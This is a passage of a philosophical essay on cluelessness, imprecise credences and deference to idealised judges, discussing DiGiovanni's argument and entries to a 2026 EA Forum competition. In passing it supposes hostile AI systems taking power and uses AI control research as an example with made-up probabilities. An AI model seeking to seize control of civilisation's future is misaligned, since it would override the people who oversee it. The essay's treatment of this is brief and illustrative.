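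DiGiovanni reports a suggestion by Greaves and others that people who resist precise numbers may just be uncomfortable committing to one. He says his worry is instead that an agent who names a number has no reason to choose that one over another. He also denies that the range represents uncertainty about a true figure that more thought would reveal. On his account, the evidence and the principles of good reasoning may never determine a single figure. If so, the full-reasoning verdict V* is itself a range, and its sign can be indeterminate even for an observer with unlimited computing power. West's R, which measures how far V* is likely to be from the agent's estimate, presupposes that V* is a single number.

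### A range that straddles zero

Suppose a foundation is choosing between programmes A and B. If a certain hypothesis about the distant future is true, A will do 8 units more good than B, and if the hypothesis is false, A will do 7 units less. When the foundation gives the hypothesis a probability p, the expected advantage of A over B is

8p − 7(1 − p) = 15p − 7.

A foundation with a precise credence of 50% would put the advantage at +0.5 and choose A. But suppose its evidence gives it no reason to favour any value of p between one third and two thirds over any other. The advantage then ranges from −2 to +3. It changes sign at p = 7/15, or about 47%, and the foundation has no basis for deciding whether p is above or below that point. DiGiovanni would call A and B *incomparable*, because A is better on some admissible values of p and worse on others.

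Incomparable actions are not equally good. If A and B were exactly equal, any improvement to A would make it the better choice. Suppose instead that a donor offers the foundation a bonus worth 0.1 units, on every assignment, if it chooses A:

| Bonus for choosing A | Advantage of A over B | Result under maximality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to +3 | Incomparable |
| 0.1 | −1.9 to +3.1 | Incomparable |
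| 2.1 | +0.1 to +5.1 | A is better |

Philosophers call the small bonus a *mild sweetening*. It can show what kind of uncertainty a person has. If she declines to choose because she thinks the options are exactly balanced, adding a mild sweetening to one option should lead her to choose it. If she still declines, her uncertainty is more like the foundation's. In DiGiovanni's example of the open letter, the mild sweetening is the increase from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, which he thinks should leave an undecided person as undecided as before.

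Two actions can be comparable even when their ranges of expected value overlap. If B's value could be anything from −100 to +100 but A's is always one unit higher, then A is better on every assignment. DiGiovanni's rule therefore compares the actions one assignment at a time. A large uncertainty that affects both actions equally doesn't change the comparison, but he thinks the unknown effects of real actions rarely match that closely.

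Critics have argued that an agent with incomparable options can lose value without gaining anything. The foundation might start with A plus the bonus. It may swap this for B, since neither is better, and then swap B for A without the bonus. After two permissible trades, it has lost 0.1 units on every assignment. DiGiovanni replies that this argument requires decision-tree separability, which is roughly the principle that an agent must treat each later choice as the start of a new problem. Without it, a foundation that remembers giving up the bonus can refuse the second trade. DiGiovanni finds separability much less plausible than his normative premise, and adds that even a successful argument of this kind would not show whether A or B has the better consequences.

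### Why the range is supposed to be wide

Imprecise credences prevent a comparison between two actions only if the range of differences in expected value includes both positive and negative values. Greaves and MacAskill accept some imprecision but deny that it has this effect on their favoured causes. They doubt that any reasonable set of credences includes one on which efforts to reduce risks from AI would be expected to save only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how badly such efforts might backfire.

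DiGiovanni gives two main reasons for wide ranges. One concerns the "catch-all", the set of possible worlds that none of the agent's hypotheses cover. Suppose a person campaigning for the welfare of AI systems realises that public sympathy for these systems could help hostile ones take power. She now has another reason to worry about her campaign. She may also have reason to be more pessimistic about the considerations she has not yet discovered, but to know how much more, she would have to know how likely she was to notice this sort of problem. People who like to act may tend to think of reasons for acting, while cautious people may notice more of the dangers. What people notice also depends on their interests and whom they talk to. DiGiovanni denies that unknown effects cancel out because there are general reasons pointing in both directions, including these biases.

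The other reason applies even to the possibilities she has thought of. She could try to divide the future into finer and finer categories until each has a fairly definite value. But each yes-or-no question she adds doubles the number of categories, so twenty questions produce more than a million. She can work through only a few questions, so each of her categories will still contain some futures in which the campaign helps and others in which it does harm.

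An intervention can also go wrong at two stages. It may fail to bring about the intended outcome, or have side effects that matter more. Or it may succeed, and the outcome may not be an improvement. DiGiovanni uses the example of AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad aims. In his model, this work might lower by two percentage points the chance that such systems permanently determine the future of civilisation, or raise it by one, perhaps by making AI companies complacent. He says that he made these numbers up, and that their arbitrariness is the point, because nothing would justify a narrower range.

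The model shows how a sign can become indeterminate, but not that it is indeterminate in reality, because the conclusion depends on ranges that DiGiovanni chose. A researcher with good grounds for ruling out the harmful end of those ranges would get a positive sign from the same equation. The dispute is about what counts as good grounds, which more algebra won't settle.

DiGiovanni's historical evidence is a pessimistic induction from past discoveries that reversed the apparent value of an action. In *AMA*, West mentions another example, which DiGiovanni takes from Greaves and MacAskill. A person in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific and industrial revolutions, and might instead have supported spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. West thinks such examples are less compelling than they first appear, partly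 because research on historical persistence generally finds weaker long-run effects than people might imagine. Weaker effects would make the medieval mistake smaller, but a small effect in the wrong direction would still be a sign flip.

DiGiovanni's conclusion also creates a problem for the induction. To count a past discovery as a sign flip, one has to judge that the earlier view was mistaken and the later one more accurate. If every impartial comparison is unjustified, the later view is unjustified too. He can still use the cases to show that such judgements are unstable, but they are not known errors in the way that a forecaster's wrong predictions are.

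DiGiovanni thinks that enough information and modelling could overcome cluelessness in principle. He guesses that people are slowly improving, because rapid progress in AI puts them in a better position than earlier generations to reason about what will govern the far future. But when West asked him whether a theory of how movements influence new technologies, about as good as 20th-century economics, would be enough, he doubted it. Success at predicting events a few years ahead might not carry over to the far future, and a theory that captured the far future directly would have to compress an enormously complicated set of causes while remaining simple enough to use.

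### Why a sandwich is different

DiGiovanni exempts eating a sandwich from the claim that coarse understanding makes actions incomparable, because the mechanisms are familiar and there is a long record of success. Neither ground requires precise credences. Suppose a hungry person's admissible credences put the benefit of eating a sandwich at anywhere from 4 to 6 units. She can't justify choosing 5 over 4.7 as her estimate, but every figure in the range favours eating, so the imprecision doesn't affect her choice. For DiGiovanni, actions become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the details.

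The exemption covers only the eater's local goals, such as satisfying her hunger without being poisoned. DiGiovanni's conclusion still applies in full to the sandwich's effect on all sentient beings for the rest of time, which is as hard to know as the effect of anything else. This makes the exemption less puzzling, because the verdict on an act can be predictable when judged by local goals but unpredictable when judged by total consequences. Meeting those local goals is therefore no evidence that people can judge the total consequences of eating the sandwich.

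Gregory Lewis has suggested that intuitions about the total consequences need only be slightly better than chance to justify a preference. DiGiovanni accepts that research on near-term forecasting provides weak evidence that they are. But he thinks the agent also has to consider how her intuitions might be systematically wrong, for instance because they rest on a biased sample of hypotheses, and he sees no principled way to weigh this possibility against the forecasting evidence. If she cannot tell whether her intuitions are slightly better or slightly worse than chance, they cannot justify a preference.

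### The 2026 competition

EA Forum's *CFP*, the call for entries to the competition that West and Dickens entered, invited critics to attack a premise or the inference from the premises to the conclusion, or to accept the conclusion and explain what an altruist should do anyway. It offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution. None of the 76 entries won that prize, which remains open.

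The three judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Clifton, who had collaborated with DiGiovanni on related work. A commenter on the announcement worried about letting an author judge criticisms of his own work. The organiser agreed that this was not ideal and said he had tried to recruit other experts. The judges' failure to change their minds is therefore weak evidence that the argument is sound, though their written comments contain specific objections that readers can assess for themselves.

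**Mixed actions.** Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500 with an example in which a person can save lives by betting on a statement X. She can save 100 people if X is true, save 100 if X is false, or save one for certain. She has no idea whether X is true, and her admissible probabilities run from below 1% to above 99%. Each bet is worse than saving one person on some of these probabilities, so DiGiovanni's normative premise implies that she is not justified in preferring either bet to the single certain rescue. Thornley finds this implausible, since the certain rescue is never the best of the three. He then lets her toss a fair coin to decide which bet to make:

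| Probability of X | Bet on X | Bet against X | Save one for certain | Toss a coin between the bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 99.5 | 1 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 99.5% | 99.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |

The coin toss averages the two bets, so it saves 50 people in expectation whatever the probability of X. It beats the certain rescue on every admissible probability, so by DiGiovanni's own standard she is justified in preferring it. She still can't estimate the probability of X or predict the observer's verdict on the two bets.

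A theorem extends this result. Under certain technical conditions, if an action is not the best on any admissible assignment, some random mixture of the other actions beats it on all of them. Thornley can therefore refute the claim that no impartial preference is ever justified by finding one real action that is never the best. He proposes a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, because he doubts that reflection could ever lead someone to conclude that giving $5 is better than giving $4.99 and also better than giving $5.01.

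A commenter objected to this step because, if a cent makes no difference, the three donations are tied, and an action that ties for best can't be ruled out as never the best. Jim Buhler objected that the test would rule out almost any donation. Thornley replied that extreme choices, such as giving away all one's money, should pass, but admitted that even these might fail when compared with giving the money a millisecond earlier or later. The coin example is sound, but it is much less clear that agents can identify actions like the certain rescue in real life.

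Thornley also recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one admissible assignment, such as the one a person would give if forced to name numbers. Clifton, whose comments appear in Aldred and Tremlett's results, called the argument neat but thought that being best on one assignment is very weak support for an action. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company, for example, might be best on one assignment and terrible on another. He also noticed that a person who prefers the coin toss may not want to follow through with it, because once the coin has landed she holds an ordinary bet, which is again incomparable with saving one person for certain.

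In a discussion with Thornley, Clifton suggested removing the preference for the coin toss by adding more admissible assignments, including some on which X is almost certainly false if the coin lands heads. On those assignments, the toss could lead her to the losing bet. Thornley thought this was a fairly good option for defenders of imprecision, but questioned why a reasonable person would admit assignments that link an unrelated statement to a fair coin. The change preserves incomparability by making the set represent something other than what she could believe after careful thought.

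**Degrees of justification.** Vinding (2026) argues in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* that the maximality rule gives too much power to a single dissenting assignment. He imagines a group of beings who face torture for the rest of their lives. One action might prevent all of it, but on the least favourable assignment it adds a nanosecond of torture. Under maximality, this action and doing nothing are incomparable. A tiny piece of evidence that removed the nanosecond would make the action clearly better, although all the earlier evidence in its favour had made no difference. The index of entries for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists two other essays with objections to maximality in their titles.

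Vinding would like preferences to come in degrees. When an action's expected value runs from a negative number to a positive one, relative to doing nothing, his simplest measure is

D = midpoint of the range ÷ half its width.

D is close to 1 when almost the whole range is positive and close to −1 when almost all of it is negative. If we treat B as doing nothing, the foundation's range of −2 to +3 has a midpoint of 0.5 and a half-width of 2.5, so D is 0.20. The bonus of 0.1 raises D to 0.24. A mild sweetening now makes a small difference, as Vinding thinks it should.

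The measure depends heavily on where the range ends. If the foundation's credence ran from 30% to 60% instead of from 33% to 67%, the advantage would run from −2.5 to +2 and D would be about −0.11, so a small change in a vague boundary would reverse the preference. In his comments on the essay, DiGiovanni raises this kind of worry about the total consequences of real actions, where he sees no reason to think that the upper end is further from zero than the lower. Vinding answers that cases near zero may well remain indeterminate, but that they form a much narrower band than the cases maximality leaves undecided. His reply works if the evidence sometimes puts the midpoint well away from zero, which DiGiovanni doubts for far-reaching actions.

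Vinding also proposes a way to compare two actions, each with its own range, by subtracting one midpoint from the other and dividing by the sum of the half-widths. Clifton objected that adding the same background consequences to both actions could reverse the result. Vinding constructed an example himself, with four admissible assignments:

| Prospect | Expected values on the four assignments | Range |
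|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 |
| A plus background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B plus background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 |

The background adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both actions, which leaves every difference between A and B unchanged but moves Vinding's measure from +0.5 to −0.5. He suggests that this may be acceptable, because the background affects how good or bad the total could be. But it is a serious drawback in a measure of which action does more good, because a donor's choice between two charities could depend on events in a distant galaxy that neither charity affects.

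Mogensen praised the essay's clarity and rigour but wondered how to understand a graded answer to the yes-or-no question of whether one action is at least as good as another. Clifton found the idea of graded preferences novel, but thought the boundaries of a real person's credences are so fuzzy that she might not even be able to say to what degree one action is better than another. Vinding treats the formulas as illustrations and puts more weight on the general case for degrees. He advises investing in research and in flexible resources, such as money and capable people, that better-informed altruists could use later. DiGiovanni replied that these investments would also have large unintended effects, so their total value is no easier to estimate.

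*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), written under the name Impartial Partially, proposes that an agent ask how an action affects each person separately, set aside everyone for whom the answer is indeterminate, and choose on behalf of the rest. DiGiovanni admired the reasoning but suspected that the method would not guide action. A malaria charity seems likely to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so the agent would still have to weigh one group against the other.

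Pedro Afonso, who also questioned West's comparison with chess programs, argues that imprecision causes problems for any decision procedure. In *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness* (2026), he considers an agent who can choose A or B and cares about whether a certain event happens. Either A makes the event certain and B prevents it, or the effects are reversed, and she has no probabilities for these two possibilities. Swapping the names of the actions leaves her with the same problem, so if her choice depends only on consequences, she must choose each action with 50% probability.

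Afonso adds a principle of reflective stability. Roughly, if a rational agent can either make a decision in her usual way or hand it to someone who would decide differently, she should make it herself, provided that the two options have different consequences. He then describes two such choices. In the first, the other person would pick A 75% of the time. In the second, the other person would always pick B, but a fair coin determines whether anyone's decision matters. If it lands tails, the event happens in the first possibility but not in the second possibility, whatever anyone does.

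| Choice | Who decides | Chance of event, first possibility | Chance of event, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The agent | 50% | 50% |
| First | The rival | 75% | 25% |
| Second | The agent | 75% | 25% |
| Second | The rival | 50% | 50% |

Reflective stability requires her to keep the decision both times. She must therefore take 50% and 50% over 75% and 25% in the first choice, and do the opposite in the second. But the two choices offer the same consequences, so an agent who cares only about consequences must choose the same way in both.

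This contradiction does not arise for an agent who gives each possibility a precise probability of one half. For her, every option gives the event an overall chance of 50%, so the options have the same consequences and the stability principle doesn't apply. Imprecision is therefore a disadvantage here, though this doesn't show that precise credences are justified. Afonso, whose entry won no prize, allows that the right response may be to revise the stability principle, or that there may be no proper way to act in some states of uncertainty.

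### What DiGiovanni clarified afterwards

On 1 September 2026, three days after the results came out, DiGiovanni published a list of misunderstandings in the entries. He requires an agent to have only an expectation, which can be rough and informal, of what her idealised self would conclude. Some critics had thought he required her to know the conclusion. If she has exactly as much reason to think the idealised value is x as −x, for every x, she should expect zero, so simple cluelessness poses no problem for him. He added that the idealised value may be imprecise, and that strictly speaking his argument does not depend on deferring to the idealised self.

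He says there are positive grounds for expecting weighty considerations both for and against acting, and that their relative weight is ambiguous. Ignoring everything one has not thought of wouldn't help, because the possibilities one has thought of are still too coarse to evaluate. Other critics had attributed to him the view that an unknown drawback *might* exist, and that this possibility alone defeats any reason for acting. That would be a poor argument, since an unknown benefit might exist too.

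He also considered the worry that people do not actually have sets of probabilities in their heads, so any claim about how imprecise their credences are might be made up. He answered that informal judgements of imprecision can be reasonable without a formal measure, and that anyone who rejects them needs to show that they are arbitrary. But his critics can defend their informal judgements of value in much the same way. If a person can tell without a formula that her credences about the far future are too imprecise to compare two actions, why can she never tell without a formula that one action is better? The two judgements do differ, because whether one action is better depends on a vast number of consequences she cannot see, while judging her credences too imprecise only requires her to notice how little she can see. I think this difference makes severe imprecision a reasonable conclusion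 for many far-reaching choices, but it does not establish that no two actions can be compared.

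## The view that the verdict is the wrong standard

West and DiGiovanni disagree about whether an agent can estimate the observer's verdict, but both think a good estimate would be worth acting on. Some philosophers reject that assumption. They think that what an agent should do depends on the evidence she has, and that trying to match the judgement of someone who knows more can make her choose badly even when she predicts that judgement correctly.

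### Ten miners and two shafts

Flood water is rising towards ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. A rescuer thinks the two equally likely, and she has enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten. Blocking the wrong one sends all the water to the miners and drowns them. If she blocks neither, the water divides between the shafts and nine survive.

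| Act | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved | Chance that it is the best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0% |

Most people who hear the case say she should block neither shaft. But an observer who knew where the miners were would never rank that act first, and the rescuer knows this. If she looks for the act the observer would rank first, she will rule out the only sensible option and guess between the other two.

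The miners case became widely known through a 2010 article by Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane. Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, credits it to a 1988 manuscript by Derek Parfit, and *The miners paradox* traces it back further to Donald Regan. Frank Jackson's 1991 drug case has the same structure. A doctor has one drug that would partly relieve her patient's illness and two others, one of which would cure him and the other kill him, but she doesn't know which of the two is the cure.

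Philosophers often respond by separating two senses of "ought". Wolfgang Schwarz says there is arguably an objective sense in which the rescuer ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, and a subjective sense in which she ought to block neither. Holly Smith, in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, examines a theory that makes moral obligation depend on the agent's evidence. Anyone who accepts such a theory can say that the objective "ought" is no use to the rescuer. "Block the shaft with the miners in it" is good advice, but she can't follow it because she doesn't know which shaft they are in.

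### Labels and amounts

The rescuer goes wrong because she predicts a label, "best", that leaves out how much better one act is than another. V* does include this. If she compares blocking A with blocking neither, V* is +1 when the miners are in A and −9 when they are in B. If she gives shaft A a probability of p, her estimate should be

v = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−9) = 10p − 9.

At 50% this comes to −4, so she should block neither. At 80% it is −1, so she should still block neither, even though she would be right to bet that the observer prefers blocking A. Blocking A is better only if she is more than 90% sure that the miners are in A.

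Predicting the observer's whole ranking would not help the rescuer either. The observer always ranks the right shaft first, "neither" second and the wrong shaft third. With even odds, each act has an average rank of 2, so the ranking gives her no reason to prefer any of them. In the ranking, the one life she might lose by caution counts the same as the nine she might lose by guessing.

She also has to base her estimate on what she would actually do. Suppose she describes her options as "block a shaft" and "block neither". She can be certain that the best way of blocking a shaft is better than blocking neither, because it saves ten lives. But *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) uses a version of the case to argue that even if there is a good way to do something, the way a person would actually do it may not be good. If she would guess which shaft to block, "block a shaft" would save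 five lives on average.

An estimate of the amount can still be fairly rough. Blocking neither shaft is the best choice whenever the probability that the miners are in shaft A is between 10% and 90%, so a rescuer who could say only that it was somewhere from 20% to 80% would know to block neither. Even by DiGiovanni's standard, she is justified in preferring that option, because it does best at every probability in her range.

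### How much of the objection survives

Once the agent estimates amounts, the miners case gives her no reason to ignore the observer. The case was never an objection to using the full-reasoning observer, who has only the rescuer's evidence and would also block neither. For the same reason, it doesn't undermine DiGiovanni's premise about the idealised self, which concerns expected value.

A small change to the story does create a problem for the full-reasoning observer. Suppose the rescuer finds a note from the foreman saying that he sends the miners down shaft A if the thousandth decimal digit of pi is even and down shaft B if it is odd. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out where the miners are from her evidence alone, so it would rank "neither" second. She has only a pencil and ten minutes, so for her the odds are still about even. She should again average the amounts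 and block neither. Limited computation can therefore cause the same problem as missing facts, and the same solution works.

The rival standard, answering to one's evidence, also has a difficulty. In *Evidence*, Kevin Dorst assumes that a person's evidence determines what she should believe, and argues that she must sometimes be uncertain what it supports. The farmer was in this position when she had not sorted her notebook of frost dates by rainfall. If answering to her evidence means believing what the notebook really supports, she is still trying to predict the verdict that full reasoning would reach. If it means acting on her reading of the notebook so far, her failure to sort it doesn't count against her, however much time she had.

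The remaining complaint is mainly practical. Fred Feldman argues that philosophers who replace actual results with expected ones still have no convincing reply to the charge that utilitarianism is impractical. The miners case makes averaging look easy because it has three acts, two possibilities and an agreed number of lives for each combination. A rescuer at a real mine would have to estimate many of these figures while the water rose, whichever theory of obligation she accepted.

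### Whether a fully informed self has authority

Another group of objections concerns the observer's values. *Full-information accounts*, in the tradition of Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, hold roughly that something is good for a person if full information would lead her to want it in her own life. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) explains that these accounts are appealing because they tie a person's good to her own motivations, even though nobody expects her to become fully informed. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that we shouldn't judge the success of someone's life by goals completely alien to her.

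Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To choose between two lives, the informed self has to know what each is like to live, and for some experiences a written report isn't enough. She might live the lives one after another, but then the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. Someone who has spent thirty years in a large city, for example, can't discover what village life is like for a person who has never left the village. Sobel considers giving her amnesia after each life and restoring all her memories at the end. It is doubtful that anyone could absorb so many lives at once and judge them sensibly. She might see her ordinary self much as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage.

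If the result depends on the order in which a person samples the lives, the agent has no single V* to predict unless one order is correct. Suppose a woman would prefer the village by 3 units if she sampled it first, but the city by 2 units if she sampled the city first. Without a correct order, more computation would not settle which value she should estimate.

Connie Rosati's 1995 objections are partly about the authority of a better-informed self's advice. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Learning a vast amount could change someone's personality so much that her actual self would have no reason to accept the new self's advice. Rosati also doubts that anyone could appreciate every possible life from a single point of view, because the traits a person needs to appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating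 another.

Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. A short-tempered man may want to become gentle, for example, and more information might only make him more effective when he is angry. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that the ideal of gentleness is itself one of the man's motives, so his informed self would keep it. Sarch (2010) attacks the underlying claim that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments that Rosati gives for it and finds that none succeeds.

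These objections matter less when the agent and the observer agree about what matters. The rescuer wants to save as many miners as possible, and an observer who shares that aim doesn't need to live anyone's life to tell her how many would drown. An agent can often avoid the problem of authority by idealising only the observer's knowledge and reasoning, and keeping her own values fixed. DiGiovanni has roughly this in mind, since he calls the self in his premise *epistemically* idealised. This only partly helps an impartial altruist, who has to weigh the lives of people and animals very unlike herself. To say how bad a day in a factory farm is for a hen, she needs some of the firsthand knowledge of what lives are like that Sobel thinks an observer could not combine.

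### The entries against the idealised self

In the August 2026 competition on the EA Forum, Nuño Sempere objected that an agent should decide with the information and reasoning ability available to her. He wrote that an idealised self might simulate a coin toss in enough detail to know how it will land, but that he can still give a probability of 50%. A commenter pointed out, as DiGiovanni has, that the premise requires only a present expectation, which for the coin is also 50%.

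Sempere also argues that people can compare actions without assigning expected values. Suppose an action has a chance p of improving things by an amount P, and a smaller chance q of making them worse by a smaller amount Q. He would take it without knowing any of the four numbers. The reasoning is sound, because the expected gain pP must be larger than the expected loss qQ. But it is also a reason to expect V* to be positive, so it meets DiGiovanni's demand instead of refuting it. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can know that a far-reaching action's harms are both less likely and smaller than its benefits.

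Another entrant imagines being a weak chess player who can barely see two moves ahead. She has no idea what a grandmaster would choose, but she can still have a good reason for a move, such as that it defends her king. The example is weaker than it first appears, because defending the king usually improves a position, which is why it counts as a reason and also why a strong player is somewhat more likely to approve. If she learned that grandmasters considered the king perfectly safe in that position, she would have little reason left to defend it.

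In *One counterexample is enough*, AJ van Hoek looks for a preference that no comparison of consequences could justify. An agent discovers that her actions have an effect X that her model of the world leaves out. She can add X to the model or knowingly go on without it. If she compares these options using a model that includes X, she has already made the choice. If she uses the old model, adding X appears to make no difference. Van Hoek concludes that she should add X because a model that excludes a known and relevant part of reality is defective.

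One commenter asked what purpose the model is defective for. Van Hoek answered that the defect is in how it represents reality, and allowed that leaving X out might sometimes lead to better outcomes. That concession weakens the counterexample, because an agent can use a model that includes X to judge whether to keep tracking X. The farmer might learn that the phase of the moon affects her yield by a few cents an acre, and reasonably decide to leave it out of her planning. If she has a reason to include X whatever the consequences, that reason concerns the accuracy of her beliefs, and DiGiovanni's premise covers only preferences based on impartial good.

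### When to trust a better judge

The commenter who answered Sempere was appealing to what philosophers call *Reflection*. In its usual form, the principle is that a person who learns an expert's probabilities should adopt them as her own. *Deference Done Right* lists highly rational agents, objective chances and people's own future opinions among the experts to whom they might defer in this way. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, show that the principle fails when the expert is unsure of her own expertise. Suppose the best-informed judge is only 70% confident that she is the best-informed judge. Under Reflection, even if we suppose that she is, we should be only 70% confident of it.

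Their solution is to define deference by decisions. A person defers to a judge if, whatever the decision, she would at least as soon have the judge make it for her as make it herself. The judge uses the judge's own probabilities and the person's values, so Rosati's worry about alien values does not arise. If E is the person's expectation and E* the judge's, the condition for every decision is

E[value of the judge's choice] ≥ E[value of any option she could pick herself].

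The rescuer would gladly give this authority to an observer who knew where the miners were, because the observer would save ten and she can save only nine by deciding for herself. But if she has to guess which shaft the observer would block, she saves five on average. So it can be right to let a judge decide even when it would be a mistake to act on a guess about the judge's decision.

Dorst and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to one they call *Total Trust*. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

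E[X | E*[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

In words, if all she learns is that the judge's estimate of X is at least t, her own estimate should also be at least t. They show that the condition is also equivalent to expecting the judge's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own by every reasonable measure. Expecting this by only one measure isn't enough. In their example, a person expects the judge to do better on the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, for every proposition, but still should not trust the judge with every decision.

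It matters that X can be any quantity. Dorst and colleagues describe a person who trusts a judge's probabilities for every yes-or-no proposition, including probabilities conditional on other propositions. She considers a bet with three possible results:

| Result | Her probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First | 17% | +29 |
| Second | 56% | −3 |
| Third | 27% | −13 |

She expects to lose 0.26 on the bet. She doesn't know which of three sets of probabilities the judge holds, but all three give the bet a positive value (+6.9, +0.3 and +0.6), so the judge would accept it and she would regret handing over the decision. A person can trust a judge about which propositions are true without trusting the judge about amounts, and the rescuer's problem was also about amounts.

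Total Trust still allows an agent to disagree with the judge's exact figures. *Local Trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, whose forecasts of rain are sometimes a little too confident. If she says exactly 75%, you put the chance at 70%, but if you know only that she said 75% or more, you put it at 75%. Suppose she can spend 72 cents of your money on a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. You expect to lose 2 cents when she says exactly 75%, but to gain 3 cents on average over all the days when she would buy. You would do better still if you heard her forecast and adjusted it yourself.

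An agent who can't consult the judge has neither option. She can only average the estimates that the judge might give, and this average can mislead her even when the judge deserves her trust. In another example from Dorst and colleagues, a person thinks that a and b are equally likely. If a is true, the judge gives it a probability of 90%. If b is true, the judge gives a 20%. Suppose the person can have either 52 cents in cash or a ticket that pays $1 if a is true:

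| How she decides | Choice | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses her own estimate of the ticket, 50 cents | Cash | 52 cents |
| Uses the average of the judge's possible estimates, 55 cents | Ticket | 50 cents |
| Lets the judge decide | Ticket if a, cash if b | 76 cents |

The second row is a problem for Clifton's Ideal Reflection, which ranks actions by an average of this kind. The problem arises because this judge isn't certain which probabilities a well-informed judge would have. Dorst and colleagues show that when a judge has no such doubt, anyone who trusts it on every question must also satisfy Reflection, so her own estimate equals the average of the judge's possible estimates. A perfect reasoner presumably knows what perfect reasoning concludes, so Clifton's principle is probably safe for the observer he has in mind, but less safe for an agent who puts a real expert in the observer's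 place.

So if an agent's opinions are already consistent, the verdict she expects from a perfect reasoner equals her own estimate, and she can use either one. But a bounded agent's opinions are often inconsistent. The farmer's estimate for early planting was +$1,000, but if someone had asked her what a careful reader of her notebook would say after a dry March, she might have guessed a lower figure. That mismatch would have been a reason to sort the notebook or revise her estimate.

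Total Trust also requires a person's probabilities to be a weighted average of the probabilities she thinks the judge might have. So she can't defer to a better reasoner and still prefer B if every conclusion she thinks that reasoner might reach favours A. The theorems assume a finite list of possibilities and precise probabilities. DiGiovanni denies that anyone has precise probabilities for the far future.

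## What limited computation allows

The theorems about trusting a better judge describe people whose opinions are already consistent. No agent with limited computing time meets this condition, because making opinions consistent takes computation. To see how close such an agent can come, we can suppose that she has every relevant fact and lacks only the time to work out what they imply. The farmer might have a complete description of the atmosphere in mid-April and the laws that govern it, but a computer too slow to finish the forecast before planting time. The full-facts and full-reasoning verdicts would then be the same number, V*, as they are in chess.

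This kind of uncertainty is called *logical uncertainty*. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer programmed to work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Someone who knows the program may be unsure what it will print, but she can find out just by thinking.

MacFie (2017) points out in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* that the best answer to a single mathematical question is the right answer, which a trivial program can print. Limits on computing time therefore matter only for a method that has to handle many questions. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian make a similar point about actions. A chess program that always finds the right move eventually may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They therefore propose judging whole programs instead of single moves, and they call a program bounded-optimal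 if it does as well as possible given the machine it runs on. The positive results about limited reasoners also concern long runs of questions, so applying them to one important decision requires a further argument.

### A market in unproved statements

In Garrabrant and colleagues' framework, every statement in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n represents the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds statements to a list as it proves them.

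Prices also give expectations for unknown quantities, including a verdict like V* if it is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the prices of "V* is above 0", "above ¼", "above ½" and "above ¾" are $1, 80 cents, 50 cents and 10 cents. At this rough level of precision, the reasoner's expectation for V* is the average of the four prices, 0.60.

A *trader* is a program that reads the prices each day and places orders to buy and sell. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings under every assignment of truth and falsehood that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out. The trader *exploits* the prices if, across all days, these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit.

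For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited amount before the proof appears and gains 50 cents a day afterwards. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. If a proof shows that at least one of two statements is true, ten shares of each must be worth at least $10 together, but at prices of 20 and 30 cents they cost only $5. Prices that no trader can exploit must therefore be consistent with the logical relations between unproved statements.

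Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of prices a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. Their main theorem is that a program can generate such a sequence for any theorem prover. The program lists all the efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one trader, with less weight on those further down the list. On each day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so that trader's total gain never exceeds $1. Suitable prices exist because the rules require a trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

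In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues list twelve properties people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed the method to have only two of them, that a computer can run it and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and the other ten follow from these.

### What the prices come to reflect

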